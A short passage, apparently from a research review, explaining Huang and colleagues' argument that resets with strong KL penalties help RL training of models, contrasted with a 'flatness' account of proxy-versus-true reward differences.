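Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of resets differently. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time, an answer worth 0.9 80% of the time, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. A small gradient step on the model's raw scores raises the average reward but makes the best answer rarer, because the common answer's score rises faster. They prove that this can continue until the best answer almost disappears and training stalls, even with exact gradients and a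 KL penalty toward the original model. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent most improvement. With resets, every round can have a strong penalty, and the gains still accumulate.

Their full guarantees cover a simplified class of models and assume that the optimized reward is the true reward. They can explain why resets make training more efficient, but not why two runs with similar proxy rewards had such different true rewards. The flatness account addresses that difference directly, although its evidence in language models is limited to correlations and results from a few training tasks.
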